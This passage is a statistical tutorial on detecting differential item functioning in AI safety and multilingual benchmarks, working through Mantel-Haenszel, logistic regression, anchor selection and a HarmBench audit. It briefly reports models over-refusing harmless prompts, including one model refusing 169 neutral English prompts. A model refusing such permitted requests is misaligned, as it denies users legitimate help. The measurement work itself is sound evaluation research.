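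The National Center for Education Statistics applies the same three classes to the US national school assessment and asks for at least 700 students in the larger group and 300 in the smaller, as described in *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the class C rule often had low detection rates even in large samples. *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection* tested a different rule, which combines each item's estimate with the usual amount of DIF in the other items, then weighs the loss from missing an item against the loss from a false alarm. Under reasonable assumptions about those losses, it did better than the A, B and C classes, especially in small samples.

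### Logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure summarises all bands in one odds ratio, so it can miss an item that favours one group among weak examinees and the other among strong ones. Suppose that 10, 20 and 30 of the 40 closed models in the three bands pass a third request, but 20 of the 40 open-weight models pass it in every band. This might happen if the open-weight models misread the request, so that whether they pass is unrelated to how safe they are. The odds ratios in the three bands are 1/3, 1 and 3, and the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

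Logistic regression can detect this. The model is

log-odds of a pass = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group,

where group is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The analyst fits it with the score alone, then adds the group term, then the product of score and group. If the group term improves the fit, the item has *uniform DIF*: the gap in log-odds is the same at every score. If the product improves it further, the item has *nonuniform DIF*, and the gap changes with the score. In both cases the analyst doubles the gain in log-likelihood and compares it with the same 3.84 as before.

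Coding the bands as 0, 1 and 2 gives the following results for the first and third requests.

| | First request | Third request |
|---|---|---|
| Score (b₁) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Group (b₂) | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| Score × group (b₃) | 0 | −1.10 |
| Common odds ratio | 3 | 1 |
| Type of DIF | Uniform | Nonuniform |

For the first request, b₂ is −ln 3, so the regression agrees with the Mantel-Haenszel result. For the third, the statistic for the product term is 10.8, and a value that large would occur by chance in about 1 in 1,000 cases. An analyst who prefers the Mantel-Haenszel procedure can add a test for a trend in the odds ratios across bands. *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity* (Penfield, 2003) simulated this combination and found good power and few false alarms under a variety of conditions.

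Logistic regression can also use the exact score instead of bands and test more than one grouping at a time. Wallin and Huang give the example of an item that shows little DIF by gender or by language but works differently for multilingual girls. To find it, the analyst adds a term for the combination after the separate terms for gender and language.

### Comparing item parameters

Item response theory offers a third approach: estimate the item's difficulty in each group and test the difference. Suppose that a request has a difficulty of 0.2 logits for closed models, with a standard error of 0.15, and 0.9 for open-weight models, with a standard error of 0.20. The difference divided by its standard error is

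(0.9 − 0.2) / √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 2.8,

which is above the usual cutoff of 1.96. This is a Wald test, and for item parameters it also goes by the name of Lord's test. Alternatively, the analyst can fit the whole model twice, once with the item's parameters equal across groups and once with them free, and compare the fit.

These tests need anchor items, whose parameters the analyst holds equal across groups. Briggs explains in the tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* that without anchors, software that analyses each group separately usually sets both averages to zero, so if one group's average is really 0.5 higher, every item appears to have 0.5 of DIF.

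The extra work pays off when items differ in *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of a pass rises with the examinee's level. The two-parameter model includes it:

log-odds of a pass = discrimination × (level − difficulty).

An item has uniform DIF if only its difficulty differs between groups, and nonuniform DIF if its discrimination differs. When items differ in discrimination, the total score no longer contains all the information in the responses about the level, as it does in the Rasch model. Wallin and Huang note that an item without DIF can then look different in two groups with the same total, just because the groups differ in level. This matters in practice for safety benchmarks. In the MultiJail study of ten languages, Zhang and colleagues found that the two-parameter model fitted better than the Rasch model, with discriminations from 0.27 to 8.11.

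| Method | When to prefer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | Small samples, and DIF that probably runs the same way at every level | Can miss nonuniform DIF, and needs both groups in the same bands |
| Logistic regression | DIF that may change with the level, or several group variables | Usually still relies on the total score |
| Comparison of item parameters | Items that differ in discrimination, with hundreds of examinees per group | Needs an anchor and a model that fits |

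The Mantel-Haenszel procedure doesn't always work on small samples. Zhang and colleagues tried it as a check on their main model, but about 32% of the comparisons between English and another language produced no result because the bands were empty or nearly empty. A worst-case classification also put almost every prompt in class C. They attribute both problems to the large overall differences between languages, and relied on logistic regression as their main check instead.

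### Ratings with more than two categories

Many evaluations score replies on a scale, such as 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe). The Mantel test extends the Mantel-Haenszel method to these ratings by comparing the sum of one group's ratings in each band with the sum expected if group made no difference. NCES uses it for multi-category questions and sorts them into classes AA, BB and CC.

A simpler measure is the *standardized mean difference*. The analyst subtracts the reference group's average rating from the focal group's in each band, then averages these differences, weighting each band by its share of the focal group. Suppose the bands contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the focal group, and the differences are −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The weighted average is −0.15 − 0.06 − 0.02 = −0.23 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, dividing by it gives an effect size of −0.21. Maeda and Lu use boundaries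 of 0.17 for intermediate DIF and 0.25 for large DIF, so this item would be intermediate if the difference is statistically significant.

Significance tests need a good matching score, and a short rating form doesn't provide one. Some national writing assessments give each student only two questions, each with six categories. NCES considers this too little information for the tests and reports the standardized mean difference only as a description. An evaluation with two rating questions per reply should probably do the same.

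Ordinal logistic regression shows where on the scale the groups differ. It models the odds of a rating of at least 2, at least 3 and so on. If the group effect is the same at each step, one group rates higher across the whole scale. If the effect appears only at the last step, the groups may agree about which replies are harmful and differ only in how often they give the top rating.

Some researchers reduce the scale to pass and fail. Zhang and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe and lower scores as unsafe. They lost little information because most scores were at the extremes, and an ordinal model ranked the language models almost identically. But researchers can't detect a group difference between a 4 and a 5 from pass-fail scores.

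### Cleaning the matching score

Analysts usually correct for DIF in the matching score by purification, which means removing flagged items from the score and testing again. ETS does this in two steps, and other analysts repeat it until they flag the same items twice in a row.

Purification works only when most items are free of DIF, as a small example shows. Matching on the total score makes apparent DIF average roughly zero across the test, so an item's apparent DIF is about its true DIF minus the average true DIF. Suppose that some of 20 equally difficult prompts are 1 logit harder for the focal group, and the analyst flags any difference above 0.43 logits. The results below ignore sampling error.

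| Affected prompts | Affected prompts appear | Clean prompts appear | Flagged | After purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 0.8 harder | 0.2 easier | The 4 affected prompts | Correct result |
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 harder | 0.5 easier | All 20 | No prompts left to match on |
| 14 of 20 | 0.3 harder | 0.7 easier | The 6 clean prompts | Affected prompts appear clean, and clean ones 1 logit too easy |

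When 14 prompts are affected, the procedure removes exactly the prompts it should keep. This produces a wrong result, and running the procedure again gives the same result.

The direction of DIF matters as well as the number of items that show it. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, simulated 40 conditions. Purification generally improved the results when all the DIF ran in one direction, but made them slightly worse when DIF in the two directions cancelled out, because the original score was already sound. They recommend purifying if nothing is known about the pattern, because the possible loss is small.

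Zhang and colleagues found that purification left them with no anchors, because it required a prompt to work the same way in all ten languages. Instead, they ran Lord's test between English and each of the other languages and kept as anchors the 40 prompts with the smallest average differences. They checked this rule on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had DIF, and repeated each condition 300 times. The table shows what share of the 40 anchors had DIF.

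| Prompts with DIF | Half in each direction | 59% in one direction, as in the real data | All in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

When half the prompts had DIF in the same direction, the rule did worse than choosing anchors at random. The results in the middle column are better, but the amounts of DIF used there come from the researchers' own estimates, which already depend on their anchors. In the real data, logistic regression flagged the chosen anchors for nonuniform DIF in an average of three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the other prompts. The anchors were therefore better than the other prompts but still far from free of DIF. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by pulling the anchors' DIF strongly towards zero instead of fixing it at zero.

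### Robust and penalised methods

Other methods estimate DIF for all items together and don't require a list of anchors. They still have to separate DIF from impact, which they do by assuming that DIF is rare or small.

Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items that are easier for the focal group by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. One rule is to subtract a constant from all five values and count it as impact instead of DIF, choosing the constant that minimizes the sum of the absolute values that remain. The sum is 1.4 with a constant of 0 and 2.6 with a constant of 0.8, which would make the fifth item the anchor. The median always gives the smallest sum. Here the median is 0, which is the right answer. But if the third item were also 0.6 logits easier, the median would be 0.6. Subtracting it would make two affected items appear free of DIF and the two clean items appear to have it.

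*Robust scaling* treats items with DIF as outliers when it lines up the two groups' difficulties, so a few bad items have little influence. *Penalised estimation*, such as the lasso, looks for the parameters that maximise

log-likelihood − λ × (sum of the absolute DIF of all items).

A larger λ sets more DIF estimates to exactly zero, and the items with zero estimates serve as anchors. Zhang and colleagues used a related Bayesian method, the horseshoe prior, which shrinks most prompts' DIF towards zero but allows a few large values.

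These methods avoid the step-by-step errors of purification but complicate significance tests. The penalty shrinks real DIF along with noise, and researchers use the same data to choose the anchors and test the items. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) reports that neither purification nor penalised estimation guarantees valid p-values. Its own method, based on the smallest-total rule, gives valid p-values if the rule's assumption holds. *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential item functioning* (2023) corrects the penalised estimates. In simulations, the corrected estimates were less biased than those from refitting the model without the penalty, but also less certain. They were sometimes nearly as good as if the researchers had known the right anchors.

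Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF in one direction, a particular risk with dialect prompts, among the field's unsolved problems. They advise against simply picking the best-fitting model when plausible assumptions lead to different results.

### Testing many items at once

Comparing 315 prompts between English and nine other languages takes 2,835 tests. If no prompt had any DIF, testing at the 5% significance level would still flag about 142 of these comparisons. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study published by the testing company ACT, notes that when only about 5% of exam items are flagged, many of the flags may be false. Stricter cutoffs produce fewer false flags but miss more items that do have DIF.

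The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags among all flags, typically to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The analyst then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that item and all those before it.

Briggs's tutorial provides example data from a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. Eight items have a Mantel-Haenszel p-value below 0.05, although chance alone would produce one or two. The third, fourth and fifth smallest p-values are 0.0032, 0.0049 and 0.0126, and their limits are 0.0048, 0.0065 and 0.0081, so the procedure keeps four items. Three of these are in class B by size and one is in class A. Applying both criteria therefore reduces the eight flagged items to three, a manageable number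 for experts to review.

Standard cutoffs also assume that the test statistic behaves as theory predicts, which is doubtful with few examinees or a purified score. Simulation avoids this assumption. Briggs describes lordif, a program that combines ordinal logistic regression with item response theory and can do the following:

1. Fit a model without DIF, keeping any difference in level between the groups.
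2. Generate many artificial data sets from that model.
3. Run the full DIF analysis on each one.
4. Use the results to set the cutoff, for example at a value that only 1% of the artificial results exceed.

The artificial data have no DIF, so any item the analysis flags in them is a false alarm. However, these simulations normally treat examinees as independent. Because related models are not, the real false-alarm rate will be higher than the simulated one. A better check for AI evaluations is to reassign the group labels at random many times, always giving models from the same family the same label, so that similarity within families affects the cutoff as it affects the real result. With only a few families, there may be too few possible reassignments for any result to be significant, which accurately reflects how little the data can show.

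### Humans and chatbots as the two groups

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, Educational Data Mining 2026) used these statistical tests to help teachers find exam questions that are especially easy or hard for AI. Students were the reference group and chatbots the focal group. The study used two exams. One had 22 chemistry questions and 931 high-school test-takers. The other was the quantitative part of a university entrance exam, with 40 questions and more than 4,800 test-takers.

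The chatbots were an older and a newer version of each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each took every test 20 times, giving 120 sets of answers per test. The researchers mixed chatbots and students at a ratio of 1 to 10, matched them on their score on all questions except the one being tested, and removed students whose scores were outside the chatbots' range. They ran the Mantel-Haenszel procedure with up to four score bands, and logistic regression with a minimum effect size that required the group terms to raise McFadden's R², a measure of fit, by at least 0.035.

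| | Chemistry (22 questions) | Entrance exam (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | 17 | 29 |
| Flagged by logistic regression | 10 | 10 |

Some gaps were very large. On a chemistry question about the conservation of matter, 98% of chatbot answers and 48% of student answers were right. On a question with a diagram of particles in a solution, 48% of chatbot answers and 92% of student answers were right. Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots did well on questions with formal rules and badly on questions that required reading diagrams, interpreting subtle wording or doing long calculations. But the experts knew which group each question favoured and didn't review any unflagged questions, so these explanations are hypotheses.

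To measure false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times and repeated both analyses. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure was too noisy to use alone and that logistic regression was far more stable. Logistic regression was far more stable on the entrance exam, where it produced no false flags and the Mantel-Haenszel procedure produced 67. However, 67 flags in 2,000 tests is 3.4%, below the 5% that the significance level allows. In chemistry, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure produced 28 false flags and logistic regression produced at least 31, mostly on three questions that barely correlated with the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend using logistic regression only on questions with a correlation of at least 0.2.

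They also describe considerable disagreement between the two methods, but both methods flagged the same 20 questions across the two tests, in opposite directions every time. This suggests that one of the analyses has a reversed sign. The logistic results match the raw pass rates in chemistry, so the error is probably in the Mantel-Haenszel signs. Neither method flagged a chemistry question that only 55% of students got right, although every chatbot answer to it was correct, possibly because the odds ratio has no finite value when one group never fails.

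The hardest problem to fix is that the 120 sets of answers came from only six chatbots. If the runs were as similar as the repeated draws in the study of numerical estimates, the 120 sets would provide less information than seven independent examinees. The researchers' false-alarm check couldn't detect this problem, because it replaced the chatbots with different students who answered independently. A fairer check would pick six students at random, copy each one's answers 20 times with a few random changes, and count how many questions the analysis flags.

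## Checking that the matching score measures one thing

Every test in the previous section treats models with the same matching score as equally safe. But if the score adds up different behaviours, two models can reach the same total in different ways. The tests will then find DIF on items that work the same way for every model.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 requests for harmful help, 50 direct and 50 hidden in stories. Requests of the same kind are equally difficult. Developer X has trained its models mainly to refuse direct requests, and developer Y has trained its models mainly to refuse those hidden in stories.

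| | Direct requests passed | Story requests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's models | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75 of 100 |
| Y's models | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 75 of 100 |

All the models have the same total, so they go into the same band. On any direct request, the odds of passing are 9 to 1 for X's models and 1.5 to 1 for Y's, an odds ratio of 6. With X as the reference group, MH D-DIF is −2.35 × ln 6 = −4.2, and its magnitude is well above the 1.5 boundary for large DIF. The story requests have equally large DIF in the other direction. With enough models, an analyst would flag all 100 requests, and purification would leave no requests to match on.

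None of these requests is faulty. A model's chance of passing a direct request depends only on how well it handles direct requests, whoever built it. If the analyst instead compares models that pass the same number of direct requests, the DIF on those requests disappears. This requires some of Y's models to do as well on direct requests as some of X's, because otherwise no models can be matched.

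### When a mixed score creates false DIF

False DIF of this kind needs two conditions (Ackerman and Ma, 2024, *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*). The item must depend on a second trait, and the groups must still differ on that trait after the analyst has matched them on the first. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) formalizes this by writing the chance of passing at a given level of the first trait as an average over the second trait, whose distribution at that level differs between the two groups.

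Chen and Jin (2018), in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, give a formula for how much of a difference remains. If both traits have the same spread in both groups and a correlation of ρ within each group, then

remaining gap in trait 2 = gap in trait 2 − ρ × gap in trait 1.

Suppose ρ is 0.4. If X's models are 2 units better on the first trait and 2 units worse on the second, matching on the first leaves a gap of −2 − 0.8 = −2.8 on the second, which is larger in size than the original gap of −2. False DIF can also occur when X's models are better on both traits. If they are 1 unit better on each, matching on the first leaves a gap of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on the second.

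Ackerman and Evans simulated the case of opposite strengths in 1994, and Ackerman and Ma describe the results. The 30 items ranged from requiring only the first trait to requiring only the second, and every item worked identically for both groups.

| Matching score | Items flagged every time |
|---|---|
| Number of correct answers | 1–9 and 22–30 |
| First trait only | 9–30 |
| Both traits, on a grid of 64 squares | None |

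When the matching score was the number of correct answers, the only items not flagged for DIF were those that needed a fairly even mix of the two traits. The last row is a best case because the grid used the true values of the traits, which real analysts never have.

A mixed score can also hide real DIF. Chen and Jin simulated groups with opposite strengths and gave one item real DIF of 0.5 logits. When they matched on the total, they detected it barely more often than the 5% expected by chance, apparently because the false DIF cancelled the real DIF. When they matched on two subscores together, false flags stayed near 5% in all their conditions, and they detected this item nearly every time with 1,000 examinees per group. For an item that needed both traits, the total worked about as well as the two subscores, but either subscore alone produced too many false flags.

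This mistake is easy to make with safety benchmarks. Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard correlated with scores on HarmBench and a similar benchmark at between −0.67 and −0.77. A strict model and a permissive one can therefore have the same combined total, and matching models on that total would produce DIF on both kinds of request.

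There is also a reason to expect one dimension. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes that one ability may dominate language models' results because all the models first learn to predict internet text. That study checked the idea on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but the idea is less convincing for refusals, which depend heavily on later training that differs between developers. Across eight safety benchmarks, Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities and three factors explained 77%. The three factors were refusal strictness, truthfulness and handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

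### Checking the number of dimensions

A *dimension* is an axis along which models differ, estimated from their answers. Analysts have three common ways to check whether one is enough.

The analyst calculates how strongly each pair of items correlates across models, then finds the eigenvalues of the resulting table. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one axis. If 100 items all correlate at 0.4, the first eigenvalue is 40.6 and the others are 0.6. If there are two kinds of item, 50 of each, with correlations of 0.4 within each kind and 0.2 between them, the first two eigenvalues are 30.6 and 10.6. The analyst then compares the eigenvalues with those from randomly generated answers for the same number of models and items, to see which are too large to be noise. With 81 models and 100 items, the largest random eigenvalue would rarely exceed about 4.5, so the 10.6 counts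 as a second dimension.

This check can find too many dimensions when items far outnumber models. Rivera and colleagues applied a version of it to 134 models and 5,055 items and got an upper limit of 22 dimensions, although their other checks supported two or three. A stricter version generates the artificial answers from a fitted one-dimensional model, so it compares the real answers with data that have one dimension instead of none.

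**Held-out prediction.** Adding dimensions never worsens a model's fit to its own data, so the analyst hides some answers during fitting and tests how well each model predicts them. The usual measure is *log-loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual answer. A lower log-loss is better, and a log-loss of 0.26 is equivalent to giving every actual answer a probability of 77%.

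If the analyst hides only scattered answers, an extra dimension can improve the predictions by capturing which models are closely related. Hiding all the answers of some models is a stricter test, and hiding whole families of models would be stricter still. When Rivera and colleagues hid all the answers of some models, the log-likelihood of the hidden answers rose by 14,718 with a second dimension, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth.

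**Residual correlations.** After fitting a one-dimensional model, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability of a pass from each result and correlates these residuals for each pair of items. If one dimension is enough, the correlations should be close to zero. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* follows the common rule that a pair is suspect if its residual correlation is more than 0.2 above the average.

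The rule works badly for the example of X and Y. If half the models come from each developer, residuals correlate at only 0.12 between two direct requests and at −0.12 between a direct request and a story, so the rule misses the problem. It would also falsely flag many pairs. With 398 items and 81 independent models, about 2,900 of the 79,003 pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance. It is more informative to compare the average correlation within each kind of prompt with the average between kinds.

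All three checks are less reliable for models than for students, because there are few models and, as *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) notes, their abilities may be skewed or clustered. An analyst should therefore look for agreement among the checks.

### The HarmBench audit

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an October 2026 audit by Stewart, Botter and colleagues, applies dimensionality checks and DIF tests to a safety benchmark. They asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain models' scores in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Of the four datasets that might measure this tendency, three were too easy, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%.

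The data covered 81 models and 398 prompts: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, scored each reply on a five-point scale. A reply passed only if both gave it the top score.

Several eigenvalues exceeded the cutoff from random data, which suggested more than one dimension. Stewart and colleagues then hid 20% of the answers, fitted a range of models to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits.

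| Model | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter model | 0.470 |
| One dimension, Rasch model | 0.330 |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass probability for each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten dimensions, without labels for the prompts | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three dimensions: direct, contextual and copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions, one for each topic | 0.255 |

Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The three-dimensional model's log-loss was lower than the best one-dimensional model's in all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067. This raised the typical probability predicted for the actual result from 72% to 77%. The seven-dimensional model did slightly better, but Stewart and colleagues preferred the three-dimensional model because it was simpler.

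The first row of the table is suspicious. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. But the published AIC values, which combine fit with a penalty for complexity, imply that its log-loss on the training data was about 0.47, compared with 0.31 for the Rasch model. Rivera and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the fitting program failed to find the best solution. The 0.258 should therefore be compared with 0.322, and the apparent improvement from 0.470 is misleading.

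Much of the extra structure came from the copyright prompts. Scores on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copying protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised. A model that can't remember a song's lyrics will pass even if it was willing to supply them. Without the copyright prompts, one dimension gave a log-loss of 0.293 and two gave 0.278. The second dimension still helped in every split, but much less.

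For the DIF tests, Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three ability bands. They also compared 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones. They simulated 5,000 data sets without DIF, recorded the largest odds ratio on any item in each, and set the cutoff at the value that only 5% of those ratios exceeded. They repeated the tests with separate matching scores for the three kinds of prompt and for the seven topics.

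| Matching score | OpenAI vs Anthropic, Mantel-Haenszel | OpenAI vs Anthropic, logistic regression | Closed vs open, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all prompts | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Three scores, by kind of prompt | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Seven scores, by topic | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The closed models passed 77.6% of prompts on average and the open-weight models 50.7%, but no prompt showed an unusual difference between the two groups once the analysts had matched the models on ability. Thirteen prompts did show one between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although the two developers' averages were similar (86.6% and 88.9%). As with developers X and Y, models with similar totals may have had different strengths.

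### Why the flags may have disappeared

A mixed score would explain the fall from 13 flags to 1, but there are other explanations. The most important is that matching on separate scores can hide real differences between developers. Suppose all 99 contextual prompts are 1 logit harder for one developer's models than their general tendency to refuse would predict. If the matching score is the total, these prompts look about 0.75 logits harder and the others about 0.25 logits easier. If the matching score uses only the contextual prompts, the DIF is zero, because the developer's weakness lowers that score by the same amount.

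The weakness is still there, but it now appears in the score instead of the items, so it counts as impact rather than DIF. An analyst who uses separate scores should therefore also report how the developers differ on each one. Stewart and colleagues recognise this problem and say their results don't rule out real differences between developers.

The choice of cutoff also makes the change look more complete than it was. With a separate 5% cutoff for each item, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 prompts under the single score and 50 under the three separate scores. About 20 would be flagged by chance if the models were independent. In the comparison of closed and open models, 16 of the 100 copyright prompts were flagged at the same cutoffs, although the stricter test flagged none.

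The strict cutoff could detect only very large DIF. The standard error for groups of this size is at least 0.74 logits, so a standard correction for 398 tests would require an odds ratio of about 17. The audit's cutoff may have been even higher for most prompts, because it was based on the largest raw odds ratio in each simulation. That ratio tends to come from prompts that nearly every model passes, where one or two failures can change it greatly.

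Related models create the opposite problem, because the simulations treated them as independent and so probably set the cutoffs too low. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier for models from one developer, the 21 OpenAI models would carry as much information as 3 independent ones, and the 11 Anthropic models as much as 2.75. Some of the 13 flags may therefore be false, caused by related models rather than mixed behaviours. The failed two-parameter fit could have caused other false flags if the single-score test used its ability estimates.

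The two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, affect every score in the audit and are also among the 81 models under test. If a judge favoured replies from its own developer's models on every prompt, no DIF test could detect the bias. If it favoured them only on contextual prompts, the bias would look like an extra dimension. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier, which would have shown how far the results depend on these two judges.

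The audit gives good evidence that a total HarmBench score mixes at least two behaviours, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behave alike on individual prompts.

### Reporting flags under more than one score

Because a total score can create false DIF and a narrow score can hide real differences, the analyst should run the test once with each and report how each item's result changes.

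| Flagged with the total | Flagged with a separate score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The item itself is a good candidate for expert review |
| Yes | No | Unresolved: the total may mix behaviours, or the developers may differ on this whole kind of prompt |
| No | Yes | Unresolved: the total may have hidden real DIF, or the separate score may be too imprecise |
| No | No | No DIF detected, which means little if there are few models |

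By this rule, at least 12 of the 13 flags in the HarmBench audit are unresolved.

The analyst should use the content of the prompts to choose the separate scores before seeing any DIF flags. Otherwise, the analyst can easily keep dividing a benchmark until the DIF disappears. If a score contains only one item, models with the same score have the same result on that item, so its DIF is always zero. Leaving the tested item out of the score avoids this, but Wallin and Huang note that DIF in the remaining items can still distort the comparison.

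## Comparing dialect and language versions of the same prompts

The HarmBench audit compared different models on the same prompts. To find out whether models treat dialect speakers differently, an evaluator instead gives each model two versions of every prompt. The standard English version serves as the reference group and the dialect version as the focal group. Each model is compared with itself, so the evaluator doesn't need to find another model with the same score. But a model's level may differ between the two versions, and that difference is usually what the evaluator wants to measure.

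Suppose 100 models answer one request in both versions.

| | Pass in dialect | Fail in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in standard English | 50 | 20 |
| Fail in standard English | 5 | 25 |

The 75 models with the same result in both versions carry no information about the difference. The other 25 split 20 to 5. McNemar's test, which checks whether chance could produce such a split, gives (20 − 5)² / 25 = 9, well above the usual cutoff of 3.84. If the dialect lowers every model's level by the same amount, the Rasch model implies that

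fall in level + extra difficulty of this prompt = ln(20 / 5) = 1.39 logits.

If the same calculation gives an average of 0.9 logits for the anchor prompts, the models' level fell by 0.9 logits and the remaining 0.49 logits for this prompt are DIF. McNemar's test alone can't separate the two. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses tests of this type to find questionnaire items that models answer in one language but not in the other. It doesn't call the result DIF, because it didn't adjust for the models' level.

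### Why a prompt can shift

The simplest cause of a gap between language versions is a faulty translation. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, 250 grade-school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten other languages. One German version asked how many girls were in the girl scouts, when the English asked how many were not. Another translation turned "5 less" into "5 times less". The scoring program also misread numbers written in the French style, such as 2.000 for 2,000. For GPT-5, translation and scoring errors explained nearly the whole gap between English and French.

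| | English | French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions and scoring | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 points |
| Corrected scoring | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 points |
| Corrected scoring and questions | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 points |

Weaker models kept a real gap. Gemma 3 12B still scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili after the corrections.

A fluent translation can also change what a question tests. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about moral judgment in which "Wrong" was translated into French as "Faux" ("false"), so the French version tests knowledge of facts instead of ethics. Across eight models, accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower on translations with at least one error, after adjusting for whether the model solved the English original. Statistically correcting for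 the errors barely changed the models' ranking, so comparing models within one language wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The shift may also be the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Gemini, given the same prompts, refused none in either language, so the translations can't be the whole explanation.

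Comparing models can help identify a faulty prompt, since most models should struggle with it, but this check can miss errors. Peter and colleagues found that most models solved a German question that said "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" because they guessed what the writer meant. *XLGoBench* (2026) adds another check for puzzles built from templates. Models scored nearly 100% in every language on easy versions of its puzzles, and gaps appeared only as the puzzles became more complex. A mistranslated template would have caused failures on the easy versions too. A DIF test only finds the prompts that shifted, so someone still has to find out why.

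### A study of translated benchmarks

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, a November 2026 study by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, is the broadest application of DIF analysis to translated benchmarks so far. They tested 102 models on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 models on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, in seven. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each language and looked for items whose difficulty shifted relative to English.

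The researchers needed anchor items to put two languages on the same scale. They ranked the items by difficulty in every language and used the quarter whose ranks varied least as anchors. On MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit false positives.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
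| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of shift, all tested items | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. On average, the shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for an item of medium difficulty and by about 38 points among the flagged items.

These percentages leave out the anchors. If none of the 63 MGSM anchors had DIF, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 36%. The average shifts are also somewhat too large because they ignore direction, so random errors do not cancel. With about 100 models, an item that half of them pass has a standard error of at least 0.2 logits in each language. Chance alone would then produce an average shift of about 0.2 logits, and more for very easy or very hard items, but this is still far below 1.14.

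Choosing anchors by stable rank assumes that an item whose rank stays the same has kept its difficulty. Like other versions of the majority rule, this can fail when most items are affected. If translation makes most items harder by the same amount, the affected items become the anchors.

Second, ranks are less sensitive to shifts in difficulty at the extremes. Suppose the difficulties of 250 items follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. An average item that becomes 1 logit harder overtakes about 62 others. An item that was already 3 logits harder than average overtakes only about 5 after the same shift, so it looks stable. The rule therefore tends to choose very easy and very hard items, whose difficulties are the least certain.

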